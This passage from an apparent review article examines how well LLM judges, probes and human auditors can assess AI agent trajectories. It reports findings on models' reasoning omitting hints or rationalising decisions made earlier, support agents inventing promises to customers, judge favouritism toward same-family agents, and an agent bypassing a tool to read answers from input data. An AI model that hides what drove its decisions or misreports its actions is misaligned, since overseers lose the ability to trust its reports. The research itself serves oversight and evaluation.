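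The visible result came from running the submitted test once on the buggy code. In 722 cases the test ran and failed, as a good test should before the fix. In 186 it ran without failing, in 232 it did not run, and in 115 the agent submitted nothing. A failing test may still be useless. For example, if the agent misspelled a function's name, the test would fail both before and after the fix.

A good test also had to pass with the developers' fix, pass again when the researchers repeated that run, and keep failing after an unrelated change to the code. Only 208 tests (16.6%) met all the conditions. Repeating the run eliminated no tests and the unrelated change eliminated only five, so in practice the endpoint was whether the developers' fix made the test pass.

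Each judge read the log and the submitted test, and rated the work from 1 to 5 on grounding, reproduction, attribution, specificity and recovery. The process score is the average of the five ratings. Cost consisted of the tokens the agent read and wrote, the time it took and the number of turns.

The researchers trained a statistical model on six repositories, used it to predict the hidden results in the seventh, and repeated this with each repository held out in turn. These predictions are called out-of-fold because each comes from a model that was not trained on the repository being predicted. A model tested on its own training data could score well by memorising quirks of that data.

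### What the five judges added

All five judges rated the same trajectories, although the reasoning judge gave usable ratings on only 1,220 of them.

| Judge | AUC alone | Gain over result and cost | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.642 | 0.014 | −0.011 to 0.050 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.676 | 0.020 | −0.014 to 0.060 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.665 | 0.023 | −0.006 to 0.065 |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning first | 0.700 | 0.018 | −0.012 to 0.057 |
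| Qwen3-32B | 0.728 | 0.050 | 0.013 to 0.095 |

Yan and colleagues calculated two kinds of interval, both by repeatedly drawing 158 tasks at random from the original 158, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the gain. The simpler kind keeps the original predictions and gives 0.020 to 0.081 for the 32B judge. The stricter kind, shown in the table, retrains the statistical models on every draw, so it also includes the uncertainty in those models. Neither fully covers the uncertainty about new repositories, because both draw individual tasks rather than whole repositories.

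That uncertainty is large because two repositories, SymPy and xarray, supplied 91% of the good tests. Two others supplied none, and Sphinx supplied one from 295 trajectories. Most of the evidence that the judge's gain carries over to new repositories therefore comes from two of the seven repositories.

The smaller judges may still add something, but too little for the analysis to detect reliably. In a check using an artificial score of known strength, the analysis reliably detected gains of about 0.024 or more, and the smaller judges' estimated gains are all below that. Comparing the judges directly is more informative. The 32B judge's gain exceeded each of the others by 0.027 to 0.036, and all four intervals excluded zero. Reasoning before scoring made the 14B judge better at ranking tests on its own but did not increase its gain.

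The pattern also appeared in a second model family. Gemma-3-27B added 0.049, while the 4B and 12B versions added 0.003 or less. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time, added 0.010. The judges and agents are all small open-weight models, far weaker than the best models of December 2026, so the study cannot show how much a current judge would add for current agents.

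### Do eight simple counters replace the judge?

The 32B judge's gain depends heavily on what the auditor already has.

| Information already available | AUC without the judge | AUC with the judge | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible result | 0.668 | 0.820 | 0.152 |
| Visible result and cost | 0.826 | 0.876 | 0.050 |
| Visible result, cost and eight counters | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.020 |

Raising the AUC from 0.826 to 0.876 reduces the share of good-bad test pairs ranked in the wrong order from 17.4% to 12.4%. That is a useful improvement, but cost data are almost free and improve the ranking about as much as the judge does. Adding cost to the visible result raises the AUC to 0.826, while adding the judge instead raises it to 0.820.

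The eight counters record events such as file reads, searches and test runs. Because the judge's gain falls to 0.020 when the model includes them, Yan and colleagues conclude that the counters can recover most of what the judge adds, and recommend logging them. The AUCs in the table don't support that conclusion well. If the counters contained the judge's information, they should have raised the baseline by themselves, but they raised it by only 0.001. The gain shrank because the model with both the judge and the counters did worse than the model with the judge alone. This is probably because patterns in the counters differ between repositories, so what the model learned from six of them did not carry over to the seventh. Logging counters takes little effort and may still be worthwhile, but these results do not show that they can replace a judge.

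The gain also fell, to 0.031 (0.002 to 0.060), when the statistical models were trained on data that included other tasks from the same repository. The baseline AUC was higher in this version, at 0.852. A company that audits agents on its own code is probably closer to this situation.

A judge's AUC on its own is a poor guide to how much it adds. All 208 good tests ran and failed on the buggy code, and so did 514 of the 1,047 bad ones. A rule that favours any test that runs and fails therefore ranks a good test above 533 of the bad ones and ties with the rest. Counting ties as half, its AUC is about 0.75, which is higher than the 32B judge's 0.728. The rule obviously adds nothing for someone who already has the visible result. (The table gives a lower figure for the visible result, probably because models trained on other repositories misjudge how common good tests are in the one held out.)

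### Telling the judge the result

The researchers also changed what the 32B judge could see, while keeping the trajectories and the rubric the same.

| What the judge saw | AUC alone | Gain over result and cost |
|---|---|---|
| The trajectory | 0.728 | 0.050 |
| The trajectory and the real fix | 0.744 | 0.052 |
| The trajectory and the visible result | 0.831 | 0.056 |
| The trajectory without tool outputs | 0.718 | 0.036 |

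Telling the judge the visible result raised its AUC by 0.103 (0.061 to 0.149). If a benchmark shows its judge the outcome, much of the judge's apparent skill at predicting quality may come from the outcome. The judge's gain over a baseline of result and cost hardly changed, from 0.050 to 0.056, because the baseline already contained the result. Most of the 0.056 is therefore more likely to come from information the judge had before it was told the result, though Yan and colleagues interpret the gain as the result in another form.

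Being told an answer can also change how a judge views the reasoning. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), seven monitors read physics solutions. Giving them false information about the correct answer greatly changed how often they flagged identical reasoning as wrong.

Showing the judge the real fix made no clear difference, which surprised the researchers. Removing the tool outputs, so that the judge had to rely on the agent's own account of its work, also made no clear difference, although the interval of −0.070 to 0.050 does not rule out a moderate effect. The 14B judge did slightly worse in the same test.

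### Where the score is worth most

A process score can help most when the visible result doesn't distinguish good tests from bad ones. The 722 tests that ran and failed all have the same visible result, and adding the judge's process score to cost raised the AUC by 0.103 over cost alone (0.022 to 0.209). Of the tests with above-median process scores, 42.0% were good, compared with 17.2% of the others.

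The difference between agents fits this explanation. For the 4B agent, result and cost predicted the hidden endpoint poorly (AUC 0.652), and the judge added 0.110. For the 8B and 14B agents, they predicted it much better (0.862 and 0.836), and the judge added only 0.020 and 0.012, with intervals that included zero. So the overall gain of 0.050 comes largely from the weakest agent. A judge might add even less for a strong agent, unless its failures are also harder to see.

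The process score was still somewhat informative when comparing runs of the same task. In 46 pairs of runs, the agent, task and visible result were the same, but only one of the two tests was good. The good test had the higher process score in 26 pairs and the lower one in nine, with ties in the other 11. Task difficulty can't explain that difference, though 46 pairs is a small sample.

The judge's practical benefit depends on the decision. If a team discards the half of the tests with the lowest predicted quality, a filter based on result and cost keeps 93.3% of the 208 good tests. Adding the judge raises that to 97.1%, or about eight more tests. The judge also improved predictions by 0.061 when they were based on the first four actions of a run. It helped little in choosing among several attempts at the same task or in deciding whether to retry.

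### Is the judge rating the process or the product?

The five ratings varied widely in how well they predicted good tests. Specificity had an AUC of 0.753, better than the average of all five. Grounding, reproduction and attribution had AUCs from 0.678 to 0.695. Recovery, the rating closest to correcting one's own mistakes, had an AUC of 0.517, barely better than guessing.

The recovery result is only weak evidence that recovering from mistakes doesn't matter. The average recovery rating was 1.26 on a scale that starts at 1, so nearly every run got the lowest rating. The runs may have contained few recoveries, or the judge may have missed them. Either way, the ratings varied too little to predict much.

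The other four ratings are close to the definition of a good test. A judge can assess whether a test is specific to the bug by reading the test, without considering how the agent wrote it. Three published metrics that the researchers ran on the same trajectories support the same conclusion.

| Metric | AUC alone | Gain over result and cost | Gain with counters included |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Bench | 0.749 | 0.053 | 0.016 |
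| Agent-as-a-Judge | 0.718 | 0.034 | 0.012 |
| TRACE | 0.575 | −0.006 | 0.000 |

*MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) scores agents by combining automatic checks of tool calls with a judge's ratings of task completion, tool use and planning. Agent-as-a-Judge has one agent evaluate another's work. Both methods cover what the agent accomplished as well as how it did so.

*Beyond the Final Answer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) introduces TRACE, which focuses on the process of tool-using agents. TRACE collects every tool result in an "evidence bank" and measures three traits. Efficiency is the share of that evidence the final answer needed, so an agent that collects five results and needs three scores 0.6. Hallucination is the share of steps whose reasoning the evidence collected so far does not support. Adaptivity is whether the agent tries a sensible alternative after a tool fails.

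When Kim and colleagues planted faults in trajectories, a version of TRACE using Claude Sonnet 4 labelled all three traits with at least 94% accuracy on their main dataset. So an accurate measure of process traits can still add nothing to predictions of a particular outcome. TRACE may improve predictions on other tasks, since an agent writing a test may need to read code that never appears in its final answer.

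Yan and colleagues did not try a judge that saw only the submitted test, so we can't tell how much of the 0.050 came from the trajectory.

### What the trajectory adds to a review of the finished code

*Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with newer models. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash each completed 113 coding tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol then reviewed every change in two harnesses. It saw the repository and the final change (the "diff"), either with or without the trajectory. A model built a list of 882 known problems by comparing each change with a reference solution that the reviewers never saw.

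| What the reviewer received | Known problems found | Median cost per review |
|---|---|---|
| Final change only | 23.0% | $0.36 to $0.56 |
| Full trajectory | 25.9% | Not reported |
| Only the messages from the trajectory | 29.0% | $0.45 to $0.60 |
| Trajectory organised into questions to check | 30.4% | $1.13 to $2.06 |

The full trajectory helped in four of the six combinations of coding model and review harness. Reviewers read only about 10% of its text, which may be why shorter or better organised versions worked better. In one run, the coding agent wrote that its new conversion code would still use functions supplied by developers. The reviewer tested this and found that the new code did not use those functions. The bug was in the diff, but the reviewer knew where to look because of the agent's message.

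Across the six combinations, reviewers with the messages matched more of the known problems than those with only the diff, and they made slightly fewer comments (1,890 against 1,945), so the improvement didn't come from commenting more. But the diff-only reviewers didn't receive the task description, which the trajectory includes, and part of the improvement may come from knowing what the user had asked for. The reviewers with organised questions also used 2.8 to 6.2 times as much input, and a diff-only reviewer allowed the same amount of input might have found more problems too.

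The benefit was smallest for code written by GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the reviewer. For that code, the full trajectory slightly lowered the share of problems found, and the organised questions raised it by only 1.6 to 2.7 points, compared with 8.5 to 11.6 points for the other two models' code. Perhaps a stronger model's trajectory contains fewer useful clues, or perhaps the reviewer accepts assumptions that it would have made itself.

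### Measuring what a test proves

A process measure may add more if it records what a step established, not only that the step took place. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, studied the checks that GPT-5.6 Sol ran while fixing bugs. They reran each check on the code as it was before the fix, and 46.0% of the passing checks they could compare also passed there. Such a check is no evidence that the agent fixed the bug. For example, a test might confirm only that a date function returns text, when the bug is that the text has the wrong format for the user's country.

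Over 643 runs, adding information about the quality of the checks raised the AUC for predicting a successful fix from 0.521 to 0.694, again on repositories the model had not seen. This gain is much larger than the 32B judge's, but the baseline was also much weaker. It contained only facts about the task, without the visible result or the cost, and was barely better than guessing. The full classification of checks uses the developers' fix, which nobody has when an agent submits its patch. Rerunning a check on the original code doesn't require the fix, so an auditor could use at least that part in practice.

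## Can an auditor trust what a trajectory says, and what a judge says about it?

An auditor can trust both the trajectory and the judge only partly. Tool calls and their outputs record what an agent did, but the reasoning the model writes can omit or misstate what produced the answer. LLM judges catch many faults when they are given every step and told to check each one. But they often miss claims that the evidence doesn't support, and they are poor at finding the first error in a long research run.

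### Does the written reasoning show how the model decided?

One way to test whether a trajectory reveals what led to an answer is to add a hint to the question and check whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. *Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) cites Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025), who found that reasoning models mentioned the hints they had used only 25% to 39% of the time. In the other cases, an auditor would read an argument for the answer that didn't mention the hint.

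More recent experiments look for a decision inside the model before it writes anything. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) recorded the hidden states of two small open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, just before their first word of reasoning. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from these states whether the model would call a tool. Its AUC was above 0.90 for both models on each of two benchmarks. The decision it read at this point matched the one at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

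To test whether the early signal influences the decision, the researchers added a fixed push to the hidden states, towards or away from calling a tool. When the models reasoned first, the strongest push reversed 11% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction. A push in an unrelated direction reversed none. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", and the only available tool set the volume. Without the push, Qwen3-4B wrote that it could not play music. With the push, it wrote that the right response was to set the volume to 100, and did so. The experiment shows that a model can write a justification for a decision it did not reason its way to, but because the push was artificial, it does not show how often this happens in ordinary use.

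How early a model fixes its answer seems to depend on whether it needs to reason. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, ran similar probes on five small models from 2024. Reasoning barely changed Gemma 2 9B's accuracy at spotting anachronisms (87.4% without, 87.8% with), and the probe predicted its final answer almost perfectly. On logical deduction, reasoning raised the same model's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%, and the probe's AUC was lower, at 0.88. For the other four models, the AUC on logical deduction was 0.69 to 0.78.

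When Cox and colleagues pushed the models towards wrong answers, the written reasoning typically went wrong in one of two ways. Some models produced a false premise, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others produced true premises and then an answer that did not follow from them. An auditor can catch both errors by checking the facts and the logic, without working out how the model actually reached its answer.

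A probe that can predict the answer early also doesn't prove that the model has settled on an answer. On an easy question, the probe may be picking up information in the prompt that already determines the answer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction for calculations that involve carrying digits. Probes could recover information about the carried digits from the prompt, but when the researchers elicited an answer directly at successive points in the reasoning, it changed considerably and usually became reliably correct only near the end.

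### What this means for counts of revision

Suppose the model in the bridge run had remembered 1934 from its training and favoured that date all along. Its text would still move from 1931 to 1934, and an auditor would count a revision that never took place. An auditor can also miss a real revision, because a model can replace one hypothesis with another and write down only the second. Ríos-García and colleagues report that 71% of runs never updated a hypothesis, but they counted only updates that the models wrote down. Nobody has measured how far such counts are off, or in which direction. Comparisons between models may also be off, because some models write out more of their thinking than others.

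Genuine changes of mind probably do occur. Jo asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. The model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs. Jo then used a second model to interpret the hidden states just before the answer in 22 of the runs. The second model read "walk" in 15 of the 22 (68%), compared with 17% of readings on unrelated text. Those 15 included five of the six runs in this sample that ended with the right answer, which suggests that the model started from "walk" and corrected itself late. Six runs are too few to establish this, and nine of the ten correct answers across all 210 runs came when the model had been allowed to reason at length.

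The problem is also less severe for agents than these experiments suggest. The models in those experiments could answer from the prompt alone, whereas a search agent cannot settle on an answer that depends on a page it has not yet found. It can still start with a strong guess, as Zhang and Li's agents did about named genes. But Zhang and Li measured the response to reversed evidence by changing the data and comparing the final answers, so that result does not depend on what the agents wrote. They did rely on the agents' text for their finding that agents noticed missing evidence without acting on it.

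### Planted faults and their clean originals

A judge can also misread an accurate record. *trajectory-judge* measures this with a simulated support desk where the correct procedure is known exactly. The agent must verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy, check eligibility, issue a refund or escalate the case, and reply. A script produces 100 flawless runs. Software then creates 300 faulty runs, 50 for each of six types of fault, each by making a single change to a flawless run and replaying it.

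Four of the six types leave the reply to the customer unchanged:

- fetching the order again instead of the policy
- requesting the policy for an invented product
- issuing a refund without checking eligibility
- refunding the wrong amount

In the other two types, the agent stops before acting or adds an invented promise to its reply.

The usual way to score a judge is recall, the share of faulty runs that it flags. But a judge that flags everything has perfect recall. *trajectory-judge* therefore also reports paired discrimination:

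discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged.

A score of 1 means the judge flags every faulty run and none of the originals, and 0 means planting a fault makes no difference to its verdicts.

A judge can have excellent recall and still be useless, as the results for Llama 3.1 8B show. It flagged 297 of the 300 faulty runs, a recall of 99%, and its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are right, was a respectable 0.85. But it also flagged all 100 clean runs. For 251 of the faulty runs, the judge had also read the clean original. It flagged 248 of those faulty runs (98.8%) and the originals of all 251 (100%), so its discrimination was −0.012.

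A larger model, Qwen2.5 14B, judged the same runs in two ways. In one, it saw only the customer's request and the reply. In the other, it saw the whole trajectory and had instructions to check each step.

| Planted fault | Reply only: recall | Reply only: discrimination | All steps: recall | All steps: discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four types that leave the reply unchanged | 54.5% | 0.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
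| Agent stops before acting | 100% | 0.66 | 96% | 0.96 |
| Invented promise in the reply | 50% | 0.16 | 18% | 0.18 |

In the first row, the reply-only judge received the same text for a faulty run as for its original, so it could not tell them apart. Its recall of 54.5% came from flagging certain kinds of case, whether or not they were faulty. It flagged 13 of 17 clean full-price refunds but none of the 50 clean runs in three other scenarios. Its recall for a given fault therefore depended on which scenarios the fault had been planted in.

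Seeing every step did not help the judge notice invented promises. One reply ended by telling the customer that the agent had cancelled a subscription, although no subscription appeared anywhere in the run. The judge went through all six steps and concluded, with a confidence of 0.92, that the agent had followed the procedure. Of the four different invented sentences, the judge flagged one, an apology with a voucher, all eight times it appeared. It flagged the other three in only one of 42 runs.

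Planted faults may be easier to catch than natural ones. When Qwen2.5 14B itself worked at the support desk for 60 runs, a rule-based checker found 13 faulty runs, and in all of them the agent had stopped too early. The step-checking judge flagged only six of those 13, along with four of the 47 runs that the checker had passed. The absence of false alarms on 100 clean runs is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. If 5% of real runs were faulty, only about 55% of the flags from a judge with that rate would be correct.

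Both models are old and small, and Yan and colleagues found that larger judges can do considerably better. But even the strongest model cannot detect a fault that leaves no evidence in its input.

### Does it help to show the judge the tool calls?

*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) studied this on a larger scale, using about 3,700 simulated customer-service conversations by 25 agent configurations. It measured success mainly through automatic checks of the database. One LLM judge saw the tool calls and the customer's goal, and rated policy compliance and whether the agent had resolved the task. Another saw only the conversation and rated it as a customer would. Three people also rated 150 conversations without knowing the outcome.

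| Rater | AUC for task success | Failures among conversations rated satisfactory | Failures among all conversations rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with tool calls and goal | 0.73 | 20.0% | 40.2% |
| Judge with conversation only | 0.49 | 32.7% | 40.2% |
| Human panel | 0.44 | 57.5% | 57.3% |

The human ratings contained essentially no information about success. Among the conversations from agents that the researchers had deliberately impaired, the panel gave its highest rating to one in which the agent was cut off mid-task and achieved nothing.

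The three people nevertheless agreed well with each other, and LLM judges closely reproduced their satisfaction ratings (ρ of about 0.83 to 0.85). So close agreement with people, which ClawTrack's judge also achieved, doesn't guarantee that a judge's scores reflect success.

The two LLM judges in *GAUGE* differed in both their rubrics and the information they saw, so comparing them cannot show which difference explains their results. *trajectory-judge* tests the two separately. On faults that leave the reply unchanged, a judge told to check each step but shown only the reply had no discrimination. Discrimination was 0.69 for a judge shown every step but told to assess only the reply, and 1.00 for one shown every step and told to check them. So the judge needed to see the steps, and the instruction to check them made it use that evidence more fully. The judge told to assess only the reply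 still caught every improper refund, but it flagged only six of 50 runs in which the agent had fetched the wrong document.

A judge that sees tool calls can still misrank agents with similar success rates. The better-informed judge in *GAUGE* ranked the 25 agents in nearly the same order as their true success rates (ρ = 0.94). But when two agents' success rates differed by less than 0.1, it preferred the worse one 31% of the time (95% interval: 12% to 50%). For pairs further apart, it was wrong less than 1% of the time. Teams choosing between two versions of the same agent are usually comparing close pairs.

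Bodhwani and colleagues also found signs of favouritism. On a seven-point scale, Claude Opus 4.8 scored agents more generously than GPT-5.5 did, and the gap was 0.75 points wider for Claude agents than for others. This comparison doesn't show whether Opus was too generous to Claude agents or GPT-5.5 was too harsh on them.

Combining verdicts did little to reduce errors. In *GAUGE*, averaging four judges left the error rate on close pairs unchanged at 31%, because the judges tended to get the same pairs wrong. In *trajectory-judge*, a majority vote over three readings by the same model tripled the cost with no measurable gain. Of the 42 invented promises that the vote missed, the model missed 32 in all three readings.

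### How well can judges find the faulty step?

Finding where a run went wrong is harder than noticing that something is wrong. Four benchmarks test this task or something close to it. AgentProcessBench (Fan and colleagues) uses step labels from human experts. *Time to REFLECT* (Leyao Wang, Yanan He and colleagues, 2026) plants single faults in deep research runs and reports. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces TELBench, built from 1,000 real research runs that contain errors. SearchAuditBench, the test set in *SearchAuditor*, consists of 1,243 failed searches.

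| Benchmark | The judge's task | Best results | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentProcessBench | Label each step correct, neutral or wrong | 81.6% of steps right; first error right in 65.8% of runs | Neutral steps |
| REFLECT | Score the original above a copy with one planted fault | 45.7% for reasoning, 54.5% for tool use, 47.5% for reports | Claims and actions that the evidence doesn't support |
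| TELBench | Mark the segments that contain harmful errors | F1 of 54.9 out of 100; first error right in 24.1% of runs | Unsupported claims and overlooked conditions |
| SearchAuditBench | Name the decisive step and the cause, and propose a repair | Exact step in 44.9% of runs; all three parts acceptable in 32.3% | Getting both step and cause right (38.1%) |

The scores are not comparable across rows. For example, AgentProcessBench includes flawless runs and counts a judge's "first error" answer as correct on them if the judge flags nothing, whereas every run in TELBench and SearchAuditBench contains an error.

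In AgentProcessBench, Gemini 3 Flash Preview with reasoning switched on was the best judge, matching the expert labels on 81.6% of steps. Experts marked roughly 63% of all steps as correct, so a judge that approved everything would score about 63%, and most of the 11 open-weight models did worse than that. The best judge's score is close to human performance. A separate group of annotators relabelled 100 of the runs without the model-written suggestions that the original experts could consult, and they agreed with the original labels on 84.1% of steps. However, the judges approve too many steps, including many neutral ones, so a run padded with harmless but pointless actions would probably score too well.

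REFLECT had each judge score the original and the faulty copy separately, and counted a tie as a miss. A judge that gave both versions 4 out of 5 therefore failed, so accuracy can fall below 50% without being worse than guessing. GPT-5.4 caught 10 of 11 structural faults in tool use, but only 37% of the cases where a tool call or its interpretation was not grounded in the evidence.

Judging one step at a time instead of the whole run raised GPT-5.4's detection of reasoning faults from 37.1% to 55.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 24.1% to 55.4%. The exception was shallow reflection, which judges spotted more easily when they read the whole run. The format that works best for most faults is therefore worse for auditing revision, where the judge must tell whether an agent seriously reconsidered its conclusion.

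**TELBench.** An agent that tries out a wrong idea and drops it has done no harm, and judges often mistake such exploration for an error. DRIFT, a method that Wang, Feng and colleagues propose, therefore follows the agent's claims through the run:

1. It lists each claim, where the agent introduced it, and where the agent began to rely on it.
2. It checks whether the evidence in the log supports the claim directly, weakly or not at all, or contradicts it.
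3. It marks as errors only the segments in which the agent relies on an unsupported or contradicted claim.

In the bridge run, 1931 enters the list as a tentative claim. The engineering page contradicts it, but the agent drops the claim before answering, so DRIFT should mark no error. If the agent answered "1931" after reading that page, DRIFT should mark the final answer as an error.

With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, DRIFT raised the F1 score from 21.9 to 54.9, while wrapping the same model in a general-purpose coding agent raised it to at most 29.8. Accuracy in locating the first error rose from 11.3% to 24.1%, but reached only 12.0% on the harder runs. DRIFT can therefore show an auditor which parts of a run to distrust, but it usually can't identify the first error.

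**SearchAuditBench.** SearchAuditor has one model read the run in three ways: as a whole, backwards from the question's unmet conditions, and forwards in time. The model then compares the three reports with the log and decides between them. With GPT-5.5, SearchAuditor fully passed 32.3% of cases, compared with 26.6% for the best alternative. On a sample of 300 runs, replacing the final comparison with a vote lowered exact localisation from 49.0% to 44.3%.

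The most common cause of failure, at 27.2%, was mishandling candidate answers, which includes failing to update an answer when stronger evidence appears. The judges knew in advance that every run had failed, so the task was easier than a routine audit. The labels are less certain than those of the other benchmarks, because only one annotator labelled each run, after seeing a model's suggestions. Some of the "errors" may be reasonable disagreements, since He and colleagues found it hard to confirm by replay that any single step had changed a result.

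### What careful human audits cost

All these benchmarks rely on people to label the data or check the labels, and *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* gives the clearest account of the work involved. Two annotators with master's degrees in computer science independently checked the same 20 deep research trajectories. Each trajectory contained about 155 actions and 286 claims, or about 8,800 items in total across the 20. At 10 to 20 seconds per item, each annotator spent 25 to 50 hours, or about 1.25 to 2.5 hours per trajectory. In 10 to 20 seconds, an annotator can compare a claim with a passage but has little time to reconstruct a long argument.

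The annotators' agreement was κ = 0.83. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Most steps in AgentProcessBench were correct, so chance alone would have produced about 53% agreement, and the experts' 89.1% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.77. People can therefore apply these criteria fairly consistently.

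Finding errors in trajectories takes experts a long time even when models suggest possible errors first. For TELBench, two models proposed possible errors in each of 2,790 trajectories before the seven experts began. The experts still spent more than 300 hours each, or at least 45 minutes of expert time per trajectory.

In the deep research study, the human audit was mainly meant to correct an automated evaluator. The annotators found discrepancies in 71% of the items they reviewed in the first round. After the researchers revised the evaluator's prompts, the share fell to about 46% in the second round and about 4% in the third. If all three rounds used the same 20 trajectories, as seems likely, the 4% probably understates the evaluator's error rate on new trajectories.

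## Does improving the process improve the result?

Changing how an agent works can improve its results, but the gains are usually modest when the comparison isolates the change. Even a large improvement in process often improves results only slightly, and sometimes not at all. An agent rewarded for a trait can also learn to display it only superficially.

Researchers can change an agent's habits by modifying the harness without changing the model, or by training the model. Most such interventions alter several things at once, as Agent-Rigor did in RigorBench's comparison of harnesses.

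### Making the agent follow the procedure

*One Step at a Time* compares two ways of giving an agent the same written business procedure. In the first, the agent has the whole procedure in its instructions from the start. In the second, a server releases one step and sends the next only after the agent reports what it did. Four open-weight models completed 15,475 trials in 13 domains, such as classifying dangerous goods and detecting referral fraud.

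In the paper, a correct answer is grounded only if the agent called at least half of the task's expected tools. Grounded accuracy is the share of all trials that end in such an answer. The table shows the change from the whole procedure to single steps across 12 domains.

| Model | Runs that followed the procedure | Grounded accuracy | Change in ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% to 95% | 61.0% to 67.5% | +2.3 points |
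| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% to 97% | 78.6% to 79.0% | −2.5 points |
| GLM 5 | 92% to 99% | 84.8% to 82.0% | −4.7 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% to 99% | 85.5% to 83.8% | −3.8 points |

Every model followed the procedure more often, but only Ministral, the smallest, clearly improved in grounded accuracy. About two-thirds of its gain came from correct answers that were now backed by tool calls, and the remaining 2.3 points could be due to chance. The other three models gave significantly fewer correct answers overall.

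In the "know your business" domain, DeepSeek V3.2 answered 73 of 90 tasks correctly when its instructions contained the whole procedure, but it reached 36 of those answers without following the procedure. When given single steps instead, it followed the procedure every time but answered only 35 tasks correctly. Following the procedure didn't lead it to the answers it had previously guessed. Kimi K2.5 did better, raising its grounded correct answers from 37 to 54. Either result may be an improvement for a bank that is required to make the checks, but DeepSeek became much worse for a user who only wants the right answer.

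The effect also depends on the procedure's structure. Averaged over the four models, grounded accuracy rose by 39.8 points in detecting faked traffic, where agents had often skipped the procedure. It fell by 21.6 points in classifying videos, where the procedure branches and an agent that sees only one step at a time cannot look ahead.

Giving the agent one step at a time changed more than its adherence to the procedure. It also shortened the instructions and added advice on matters such as empty tool results. Before the main test, the researchers used logs from the step-by-step runs to correct errors in the procedures, partly on the same tasks, but did no equivalent debugging with logs from the other condition. Step-by-step delivery also cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much. The improvement in adherence depends on the threshold. If a run must call every expected tool, adherence falls from 87% to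 84% for GLM 5 and from 89% to 83% for Kimi.

The researchers excluded a fourteenth domain, warehouse inspection, in which a better process lowered the score. A faulty barcode tool disagreed with the answer key in 41% of cases. DeepSeek scored 45% when it followed the steps and relied on the tool, and 57% when it had the whole procedure, because it then bypassed the tool and read the barcode result from the input data.

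### Undoing what followed from a mistake

An agent can follow a procedure and still go wrong after accepting a false claim, because its later steps may build on that claim. Suppose a search agent wrongly concludes that Alice runs a company, then looks up Alice's country of birth and its capital. If a later page names Bob as the chief executive, correcting only the name leaves the wrong country and capital in the agent's notes.

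Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Correcting Long-Horizon Search Agents via Tree-Structured Memory*, built a memory system, ReTree, that repairs the later notes too:

1. It stores each fact with its source, at the point in the search where the agent found it.
2. It compares new facts with the most relevant stored ones. If two conflict, a second model call checks that they really concern the same thing at the same time.
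3. It replaces the refuted fact, rewrites the summary at that point, deletes everything that came later, and resumes the search from there.

The researchers tested ReTree with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on 2,149 multi-step questions. Each agent could make up to eight web searches per question.

| What the agent keeps | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The full transcript | 30.1% |
| One short report, rewritten after each search | 40.9% |
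| A summary and a list of facts, replacing only the refuted fact | 40.4% |
| ReTree | 44.0% |

ReTree beats the full transcript by 13.9 points. The plain list of facts, which uses the same conflict detector and length limits, beats it by 10.3 points, so most of ReTree's gain does not come from undoing later conclusions. The remaining 3.6 points are the best estimate of what tracing and deleting add. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, given more than 2,000 questions, but ReTree also used 10% to 13% more tokens than the plain list.

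Even the 3.6 points may not all come from the repairs. ReTree went back to an earlier point in only 9.6% to 17.5% of runs, depending on the set of questions. If those runs produced the whole advantage, their accuracy must have risen by roughly 21 to 38 points. A gain that large is possible, but Yang and colleagues do not report the accuracy of those runs separately.

Still, this is some of the better evidence that revising properly improves answers. On the rebus puzzles, removing a model's earlier reasoning made it drop wrong answers, but it didn't end up right much more often. ReTree deletes reasoning only when the agent has found evidence for a replacement, which may be why it did better.

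### Do better research plans lead to better code?

Researchers can also directly change another part of the process, the plan. In *Structure Liberates*, Mooney, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models to write research plans from a set of cited papers. They used a larger model to prepare two kinds of training example. For "hindsight" plans, the larger model saw a summary of the paper that cited those works and reconstructed a path to it. For "foresight" plans, it saw only the cited papers and proposed a new direction. The models being trained never saw the finished paper in either case.

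An LLM judge rated the plans on eight qualities, including novelty, soundness and feasibility. Models trained on hindsight plans scored 2.0% higher than those trained on foresight plans, and their plans were more varied. The judge agreed with three human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

The researchers then gave the plans to a coding agent, GPT-5.3-Codex, which had to write a runnable repository and a short paper. One comparison agent received only the cited papers, and another received the papers and a general planning prompt. A judge from a different model family scored the results on whether the code could run, how well the work was grounded in science, and how useful it was. All the trained planners led to higher scores than both comparisons, and the hindsight planner ranked first on all three criteria.

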